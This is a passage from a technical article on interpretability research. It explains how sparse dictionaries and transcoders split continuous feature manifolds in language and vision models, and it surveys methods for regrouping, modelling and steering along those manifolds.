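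Gurnee and colleagues call this extra work the "complexity tax." They consider the feature description true but needlessly complicated, and they regard finding any true and understandable description as a considerable success. Their experience supports this, because they made little progress when they first tried to understand line breaking with probes and patching alone. They were looking for the wrong quantities, and didn't know, for instance, that the model represents position and line width separately, or that it represents the width only at line breaks. They found the right variables through the dictionary features, and then used the manifold to explain the behavior more simply.

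#### What frozen attention leaves out

A standard attribution graph doesn't show even the 100 interactions, because it treats the attention pattern as fixed. The rotation takes place in the matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$, which determine that pattern. The graph can include an edge from a width feature at the previous line break to a later feature that detects the boundary, since the head carries that information forward, but it has no edge for the position features' influence on where the head attends.

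The first graph that Gurnee and colleagues computed had edges from the previous line break to features that predict a new one, but it didn't explain the head's attention. They then used another method, which divides an attention score among pairs of features. The most important pair was a feature for a previous line of 40 to 60 characters and a feature for a current position of 35 to 50. Such pairs are entries in the table above, so this method shows the interaction but doesn't simplify it.

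These graphs do not show how the model computes its attention patterns, a general limitation that fragmentation does not cause. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. A CLT with one perfect feature for each concept would have the same gap if the attention pattern stayed frozen.

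### Grouping features into supernodes

The usual way to simplify an attribution graph is to merge features with the same role into a supernode. In the acronym example, Ameisen and colleagues merge the three features for "Digital" and add up their influence on the rest of the graph. They choose the groups by hand, based on the text that activates the features, their effects on the output, or their connections. They tried clustering features automatically by the direction each feature writes or by their connections, but no automatic method produced all the groupings they needed.

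Supernodes work well when the differences between their features don't matter, but on a manifold those differences encode the value. A supernode containing every position feature could be labeled "position in the line", but its total activation wouldn't distinguish 20 characters from 60. Keeping that information would require recording each feature's activation and the order of the features, which amounts to describing the curve. A graph for one prompt also doesn't show the whole family, because it contains only the two or three position features active on that prompt.

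The same problem affects concepts with no obvious scale. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The features also seemed to become less general as the CLT grew. A supernode called "say 'during'" would therefore contain different features on different prompts, which makes it hard to check whether a mechanism generalizes.

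*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automates the grouping by merging features with the same role and name. It evaluates the result partly with a replacement score, the fraction of the input tokens' influence on the output that passes through grouped features. This score doesn't show whether the members of a group lie on a manifold, and merging by name can't recover a family whose members have different names, such as "cold weather" and "extreme heat".

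### Fragmentation and unfaithfulness

A transcoder can also be mechanistically unfaithful, meaning that it produces accurate outputs using a different mechanism from the model's. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, separates this problem from fragmentation. Dividing a manifold among many features is a failure of simplicity, which makes a mechanism harder to understand but need not misrepresent it. Olah is more worried about unfaithfulness, because an unfaithful transcoder can mislead researchers about what the model will do on new inputs.

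Olah's example is a network that computes the absolute value of every number in a list, using two neurons for each number. A transcoder trained on random sparse lists learned the same solution. Olah then made one list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an additional feature that activates on this list and outputs the answer directly, whereas the original network still computes each absolute value separately.

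Memorizing the list lowers the sparsity penalty because one active feature can replace three. The penalty therefore causes both this fault and tiling, although the two are almost opposites, since here one feature merges three separate computations. Olah could remove the memorized feature by also training the transcoder to match the network's Jacobian, the matrix of how much each output changes in response to a small change in each input.

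#### Shortcuts across layers

CLTs can also be unfaithful by skipping steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* built a small network that computes a logical function in a known sequence of steps. A CLT could match the network's behavior while replacing a multi-step computation with a sum of single-step computations.

The sparsity penalty favors such shortcuts. Suppose the model computes *B* from *A* in one layer and *C* from *B* in the next. A faithful CLT needs one active feature for each step. If the input to the tanh is 2 for each feature, their total penalty is 1.93λ. A single feature that reads *A* and writes both *B* and *C* has a joint writing vector √2 times as long, so its penalty is 0.99λ. The shortcut works only if a thresholded readout of *A* can predict *C* well enough. When the shortcut works, the graph shows *A* causing *C* directly.

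The Copenhagen example may be a case of this. When each layer had its own transcoder, Copenhagen and Denmark features appeared to reinforce one another over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder's (CLT's) graph doesn't show this exchange, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT is unfaithful if the exchange also happens in the model.

#### Measurements on language models

Ameisen and colleagues tested faithfulness by making the same small change to the 18-layer model and to its cross-layer transcoder version, then comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they differed considerably more after further layers. Larger dictionaries were slightly less faithful. On individual prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. The graphs are therefore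 a reasonable source of hypotheses about nearby steps, but less reliable over long chains.

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of per-layer transcoders with those of the MLP layers. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity was about 0.3. It was the same for the neuron features alone, but only about 0.05 for the remaining features. In two public cross-layer transcoders, they found that the features that relied most on writing to later layers tended to match neurons least, though they call this result preliminary.

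The remaining features could still be right despite these low scores. Olah expects superposition to blur a model's Jacobian, so even a transcoder that found the right features wouldn't match it perfectly. Comparing with individual neurons also favors features that resemble neurons. But the remaining features were less likely to reappear when training started from a different random point, which is another reason to doubt that they correspond to anything definite in the model.

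Fragmentation and unfaithfulness can occur together. A set of local features may match an MLP layer closely on values common in its training data but fail on rarer ones, where a rule such as a rotation would still hold. The features with narrow ranges in GPT-2 could be an example, but Goodfire did not test this. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not examine whether the features that changed between training runs lie on continuous manifolds, so it is unknown how much of the instability they measured comes from runs dividing the same curves into features differently.

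## Methods that recover whole manifolds

A dictionary that splits a manifold across several features usually still contains the information needed to rebuild it, so researchers can regroup the features after training. They can also design a dictionary in which a single unit can represent a whole curve. If they already know which variable they are looking for, they can skip the dictionary and fit a shape directly to the activations.

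### Regrouping the features of a finished dictionary

Engels and colleagues grouped features by the cosine similarity of their writing directions. This finds finely tiled curves but can miss coarsely tiled ones. In Mistral 7B, they cut every link between features whose similarity was below 0.5. This would have separated five features evenly spaced around a ring, since neighbors there have a similarity of only 0.31. Under capture, the features that span a manifold may even be at right angles to each other.

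Bhalla and colleagues instead group features by when they are active. Counting how often two features are active together isn't enough, because a feature that is active on nearly every token co-occurs with everything, and two features may go together only because each goes with a third. They therefore use the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. For each token, let $s_i$ be +1 if feature *i* is active and −1 if it isn't. The model gives every pattern of activity a probability:

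$$p(s) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\prod_i e^{h_i s_i}\;\prod_{i<j} e^{J_{ij} s_i s_j}$$

The constant *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1, and $h_i$ accounts for how often feature *i* is active in general. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the direct link between features *i* and *j*. When feature *j* switches on and all other features stay fixed, the odds that feature *i* is active are multiplied by $e^{4J_{ij}}$. A coupling of 0.5 multiplies those odds by about 7.4, a coupling of −0.5 divides them by about 7.4, and a coupling of 0 means no direct link.

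Features that capture a manifold are active together, so their couplings are positive. In a shattered manifold the couplings are negative, because the Monday feature is silent whenever the Tuesday feature is active. Dilution produces a mixture of both. Strong inhibition is therefore as good a sign of a shared manifold as strong cooperation, and the procedure ignores the sign when it forms groups:

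1. Record which features are active on each token.
2. Fit the couplings so that each feature's state is as predictable as possible from the states of the others, with a penalty that discourages unnecessary couplings.
3. Divide the features into communities with strong couplings inside them, whether positive or negative.
4. Apply PCA to each community's activations and keep those in which a few components dominate.

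On the artificial data with 48 known manifolds, the resulting groups reproduced the shapes of all eight types without labels. For Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues compared five similarity measures on nine features, three each for colors, days and temperature. The measures were the cosine between writing directions, the probability that one feature is active given that another is, the correlation between activations, pointwise mutual information, and the Ising couplings. The couplings and the conditional probability separated the three manifolds most clearly, while cosine similarity and correlation failed to do so.

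The test used only nine features, and it may have been unfair to cosine similarity. Elsewhere in the study, the researchers select a manifold's top features greedily, choosing each new feature for the variance that earlier ones leave unexplained. Features chosen this way tend to point in different directions and so have low cosine similarity. The conditional probability did about as well as the Ising model and is much simpler, so this comparison gives little reason to prefer the Ising model.

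Bhalla and colleagues then ran the whole procedure on an SAE with 32,768 features. It recovered groups for temperature, color and political bias, which they already knew about. It also found a group they had not looked for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. They present this as evidence that the procedure can generate hypotheses. Testing whether Llama uses this scale of uncertainty would still require an intervention.

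Once a group of features is known, the best way to see its shape is to project the model's original activations onto the subspace spanned by the group's writing directions. In the tests on days and colors, this preserved the continuous geometry better than plotting the features' own activations.

Bhalla and colleagues warn that the procedure is unreliable and call it a workaround, not a solution. Many features respond to several unrelated things, which blurs the pattern of co-activation. The method also works worst on dilution, the case they found in Llama's SAEs, because dilution doesn't produce clear communities as capture and shattering do. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried Ising-style couplings and other correlations on dictionaries trained on vision models, and report no great success.

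### Dictionaries made of subspaces

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, changed the dictionary itself. Their block-sparse featurizer divides its code into *G* blocks of *b* numbers each. Let $D_g$ be a matrix whose *b* rows are the writing directions of block *g*, and let $z_g$ be the block's coordinates. The reconstruction is

$$\hat x = \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g$$

where *S* contains the *k* blocks with the longest coordinate vectors. With *b* = 1 this is close to a TopK SAE. With larger blocks, the featurizer is sparse in its choice of blocks but can use every coordinate inside a chosen block, and the coordinates can be negative. A circle then needs one active block at every angle, so dividing it among more blocks no longer saves anything.

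The selection depends only on the length of $z_g$, which stays the same if the axes inside the block rotate, so individual coordinates have no special meaning. To interpret a block, Fel and colleagues use the length of $z_g$ to measure how strongly the concept is present, and apply PCA to the block's outputs to see how the concept varies.

They built three versions. The "vanilla" one learns separate directions for reading and writing. The "Grassmannian" one uses the same directions for both and keeps the directions within each block at right angles to one another. The third, based on group lasso, shortens every block's coordinate vector and removes any shorter than a threshold.

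On artificial sums of known manifolds, a single block recovered between 93% and 97% of the variance of the manifold it matched, close to the maximum of 99%. A TopK SAE recovered about 53%. Fel, Kowal and Byun also report in a Goodfire post, *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, that block-sparse featurizers did better even when the SAE could use its best *b* directions against one block of size *b*.

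Fel and colleagues also tested two methods from work on language models that use multidimensional units, MFA and SMixAE. MFA assigns each activation to a single region, but the test data were sums of points from several manifolds. It recovered 38% of the variance, which rose to 88% when the researchers added up its subspaces instead. SMixAE improved from 71% to 85% when they allowed negative coordinates and made it select whole blocks. Both changes moved the methods closer to block sparsity, which is good evidence that block sparsity helps on data of this kind.

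#### What the blocks found in vision models

For DINOv3, an image model trained without labels, the true manifolds are unknown. Fel and colleagues therefore measured the bits needed to describe an activation to a given accuracy, counting the choice of active units, their values, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary. They allowed an error of 20% because coarsening the activations by that much hardly affected image classification or segmentation, though depth estimation required more accuracy.

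Most of the saving comes from needing fewer bits to specify which units are active. Suppose a dictionary has 32,768 directions and 64 are active. Specifying which ones takes about 664 bits. If the directions come in 8,192 blocks of four and 16 blocks are active, it takes only about 164 bits. But larger blocks also add bits, since each active block has more coordinates to describe. The shortest descriptions used blocks of two to four dimensions, and they were shorter than the SAE's for every dictionary size and sparsity tested.

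Blocks also left much of their space unused. When each block had 16 dimensions, the average stable rank was only about three. Stable rank is the total variance divided by the variance along the strongest direction, so it equals 1 for a straight line and 2 for a circle. Fel and colleagues conclude that DINOv3's concepts typically have two to four dimensions.

That may be an underestimate, as their own result for the curve detectors of InceptionV1 suggests. One 16-dimensional block responded to curves at every orientation, while single neurons and SAE features each covered only part of the range. As a curve rotates, the block's output traces a loop made of several waves. The wave that repeats once per turn accounts for 59% of the variance, the one that repeats twice for 18%, and the one that repeats three times for 12%. If each wave's variance is spread equally over two directions, the strongest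 direction has about 30% of the total, and the stable rank is about 3.4 even though the three waves together occupy six dimensions.

The waves may also explain why some curve neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned by 180 degrees. Those neurons could be responding to the wave that repeats twice per full turn. The single block doesn't show whether the network has one continuous feature or many separate detectors. The penalty for selecting one large block is the same whatever it contains, so training favors grouping separate detectors if they share a subspace. The regular series of waves is better evidence of a continuous feature.

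Some of the featurizer's blocks also follow physical lighting. Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D models while moving a simulated sun, then ranked the featurizer's blocks for DINOv3 by how closely their output varied with the sun's position. One block followed the amount of sunlight on the object and another the amount of cast shadow, and both were active for all twelve models. The dictionary was trained without labels, but the researchers had to know the sun's position to find these blocks.

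In SDXL, an image generator, changing the position inside a single block produced different pretzels, hats and cups of coffee. Neighboring positions gave similar images, but the grid laid over each block had no interpretable axes.

Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity would work poorly for language or video, where concepts may be hierarchical, overlapping or spread over time. Success on images is therefore weak evidence that the method would work on a language model.

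#### Blocks that split and merge

Jerpelea and Ananthram independently tested the Grassmannian version on their artificial data, which has 64 straight and 64 curved features. They also trained an SAE of the same size and tried two ways of regrouping its features after training. The table gives the average share of each feature's variance that the best matching unit or group recovered.

| Method | Features occur independently | Features tend to occur together |
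|---|---|---|
| Single SAE features | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE features regrouped with ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE features regrouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Regrouping worked fairly well until the features became correlated. It then began to group separate concepts that occurred together as if they were parts of one manifold. The correlations did not affect the blocks.

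Blocks still split some manifolds in two. The two halves were usually almost at right angles, so they divided the manifold's directions between them instead of covering different stretches of it. Different manifolds split in different training runs, and each of the 128 features fitted into a single block in at least one of ten runs. Changing the number of blocks didn't help, and raising the number of active blocks from four to eight split every feature.

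Jerpelea and Ananthram don't fully understand the cause, but they noticed that both blocks start learning the same manifold early in training and then specialize in different parts of it. Their remedy, Tournament Top-K, goes through the blocks in order of length and skips any that overlaps too much with one already chosen. If two blocks come to overlap heavily, the one that has won more often permanently excludes the other. On the correlated data, Tournament Top-K raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90%.

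The opposite error also occurred when some three-dimensional blocks combined as many as three unrelated straight features. All four attempts to fix this by offering blocks of one, two and three dimensions failed. The larger blocks tended to be chosen over the smaller ones because their coordinate vectors were longer, and correcting for size caused the smallest blocks to be chosen too often. A better arrangement with a lower loss existed, but training didn't find it.

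Jerpelea and Ananthram trained block-sparse featurizers on DINOv3 and on CLIP, a model that relates images to text, and found that most features were split among several blocks. They had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see an effect. The single-block examples of Fel and colleagues may therefore be unusually clean.

They also extended blocks to a crosscoder that reads activations from two models at once. The crosscoder often put a feature found only in the first model into the same block as an unrelated feature found only in the second, and each model's decoder used different coordinates of that block. Reserving some blocks for each model made this much rarer.

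A transcoder made of blocks would also be limited because, in the vanilla and Grassmannian versions, an active block's output is a linear function of its input. Such a block could rotate a circle, but it couldn't turn an angle θ on a plain circle into 2θ, as an MLP layer might. It could do this if the input curve already contained cos 2θ and sin 2θ components, because the block could then read those directly.

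### Features that multiply

A bilinear autoencoder replaces the usual weighted sum with a product of two. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, give each unit, or latent, an activation that can be written as

$$f(x) = (l\cdot x)(r\cdot x)$$

where *l* and *r* are learned directions. Adding several such products, with suitable weights, gives a quadratic function of the activation, and the points where that function has a fixed value form a quadratic surface. The weekday cone, $r(\cos\theta, \sin\theta, 1)$, is an example. Every point on it satisfies

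$$x_1^2 + x_2^2 - x_3^2 = 0$$

so a combination of three products can test whether an activation lies on the cone at any intensity. Researchers can work out the surface from the weights alone, without running any text through the model, which is not possible with the groups found by the Ising procedure.

These latents cannot distinguish *x* from −*x*, because negating *x* changes the sign of both factors and leaves their product the same. On a ring centered on the origin, every point therefore gives the same latent values as the point opposite it. A set of these latents can establish that an activation lies on the ring and narrow its position down to two opposite points, but choosing between them requires other information.

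*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins et al., 2026) tested the idea on language models. Combining latents consistently lowered the reconstruction error, and multidimensional shapes were very common. Autoencoders with different geometric assumptions also recovered the same input subspace, although their individual dictionary entries differed. That agreement is better evidence than the lower error, because a more flexible unit can fit activations more accurately without matching anything the model uses.

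### Building in a symmetry

Two years before the block-sparse featurizers, *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) introduced a way to link features that do the same thing at different orientations. An ordinary SAE has unrelated dictionary entries for curve detectors at 0 and 90 degrees. A group crosscoder takes InceptionV1's activation for one image and predicts the activations for 32 versions of it, covering 16 rotations and their mirror images.

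Each feature's writing vector therefore has 32 parts, one for each version. Rotating the image corresponds to shifting the parts. Two features belong to the same family if some shift or reflection makes their writing vectors nearly match, so Gorton scored each pair by the highest cosine similarity over all 32 transformations.

The resulting map had distinct clusters for families such as curves and lines, which an ordinary SAE separated less clearly. The writing vectors also reflected each feature's symmetry. A curve detector's parts matched again only after a full turn, while a line detector's parts matched after half a turn, because a line looks the same upside down. This is a good check because the symmetry of each shape is already known.

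The method works only if researchers can name the transformations in advance and apply them to the input. Rotating an image is easy, but language has few comparable transformations. Researchers could move every date in a text forward by a day, but there is no obvious equivalent for political bias or scientific uncertainty. The features also remain single directions on the input side, so the crosscoder identifies related features within a tiling but does not replace them.

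### Fitting a shape to a known variable

If the variable is known, researchers can compare possible shapes directly. Supervised multidimensional scaling does this with labeled activations. Each candidate shape implies a set of distances $D_{ij}$ between the labels, and the method looks for a linear projection *W* that reproduces them:

$$\min_W \sum_{i<j}\big(\|W(x_i - x_j)\| - D_{ij}\big)^2$$

If the weekdays lie on a circle, Sunday and Tuesday are equally far from Monday, whereas on a line starting at Monday, Sunday is six times as far away as Tuesday. Researchers scale the distances to make the errors comparable, then choose the shape with the smallest error.

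The comparison is informative only if it includes data left out of the fit. The average activations for the seven days of the week usually span six dimensions, so a linear projection can fit them perfectly to any arrangement, including a circle, a line or a random order. A much better test is to fit the projection on six days and check where it places the seventh.

The winning shape is also only the best of the candidates on the list. Distances along GPT-2's curve matched time only after Modell and colleagues stretched the scale for recent years. A list with only an evenly spaced line and a circle would not have included this stretched scale.

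### Steering along the curve

After fitting a curve, researchers can move an activation along it. Linear steering, the usual alternative, moves the activation in a straight line. On a ring of weekdays with radius 1, the straight path from Tuesday to Friday passes about 0.22 from the center, where all seven days are almost equally far away.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two kinds of path in Llama 3.1 8B. They used questions about days, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the activations at layer 28 for each answer, fitted a smooth curve through the averages, and placed 50 points along each path. They also fitted a curve to the model's normal output probabilities.

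With curved steering from Monday to Thursday, the probability moved from Monday to Tuesday, then to Wednesday and Thursday. With straight steering, it often jumped between non-adjacent days and sometimes moved to unrelated words near the middle of the path. Wurgaft and colleagues measured this by averaging the distance between the steered outputs and the curve of normal outputs. The distance between two sets of probabilities *p* and *q* is $-\log\sum_i\sqrt{p_i q_i}$, which is 0 when *p* and *q* are identical.

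| Task | Distance from normal outputs, straight path | Distance from normal outputs, curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

On average the curved path stayed 2.8 times as close. This is strong evidence that steering along the curve works better, but weaker evidence that the model uses a smooth curve. The curve passes through the averages for the intermediate answers, so steering along it should produce ordinary outputs. Straight segments joining the same averages in order would share that advantage. Layer 28 is also only four layers from the end of the model, so its activations would probably resemble the output probabilities whatever shape earlier layers use.

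A reverse experiment partly answers this objection. Wurgaft and colleagues started from a desired sequence of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. The resulting paths resembled the fitted curve more than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages. The paths didn't have to pass through the averages, but the search was limited to 32 principal components of the activations used to fit the curve.

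They also steered Llama in two dimensions, after giving it a random walk over words arranged in a five-by-five grid. Moving along one coordinate of the fitted surface changed the row and left the column almost unchanged, and moving along the other did the reverse.

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Llama 3.2 1B read random numbers from a normal distribution with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100, and the researchers tried to steer its predictions to a mean of 500 without changing the spread. Steering straight toward the average activation for a mean of 700 moved the mean but made the predictions much more spread out. This would be expected if the straight path partly activates both distributions, since an equal mixture of distributions with means of 300 and 700 would have a standard deviation of about 224. Steering along the curve kept the standard deviation close to 100. A third method,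 which followed a curve fitted to linear probes, preserved the spread only for means between 300 and 500.

Two other methods need less information about the variable. *Curveball Steering* (2026) finds a curved path with a version of PCA that also uses products of coordinates. It reports consistent improvements over linear steering in Llama and Phi models for several behavioral traits, which have no obvious numerical scale. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) learns the activation manifold with an autoencoder, without labels. Evaluating the method still requires labels, because the results are compared with a curve fitted to the outputs for known answers.

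### Choices in advance and known answers

Supervised methods can describe a variable precisely, but only after someone has thought of it. Unsupervised methods can reveal variables nobody thought to look for, such as a scale of scientific uncertainty, but the choice of block size or grouping rule can produce a manifold that isn't there. Applying the separability index of Engels and colleagues to each block or group would help guard against this, since independent features that merely share a block would score near zero.

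Each method also needs a test in which the right answer is known and in which it can fail:

| Method | Main choice in advance | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Ising grouping | How strongly to limit the couplings | Check whether it reunites features already known to tile one variable, such as character count |
| Block-sparse featurizers | Block size and number of active blocks | Mix manifolds with unrelated straight features, and count false merges as well as splits |
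| Bilinear autoencoders | How to combine latents | Include artificial manifolds that are not quadratic surfaces |
| Group crosscoders | The set of transformations | Use features with known symmetries, and add a transformation that the network doesn't respect |
| Supervised multidimensional scaling | The variable and the candidate shapes | Predict values left out of the fit, then repeat with shuffled labels |
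| Manifold steering | The variable or trait, and the endpoints | Set an exact target for the whole output distribution |

Artificial data can favor a method that shares the assumptions used to create them. A network trained on modular addition would be a fairer test, because the network learns its circles in training and Nanda and colleagues worked out which frequencies it uses. An unsupervised method should find one plane for each frequency. Rotating the representation of one input by the appropriate angle in every plane should then change the network's answer by a predictable amount.
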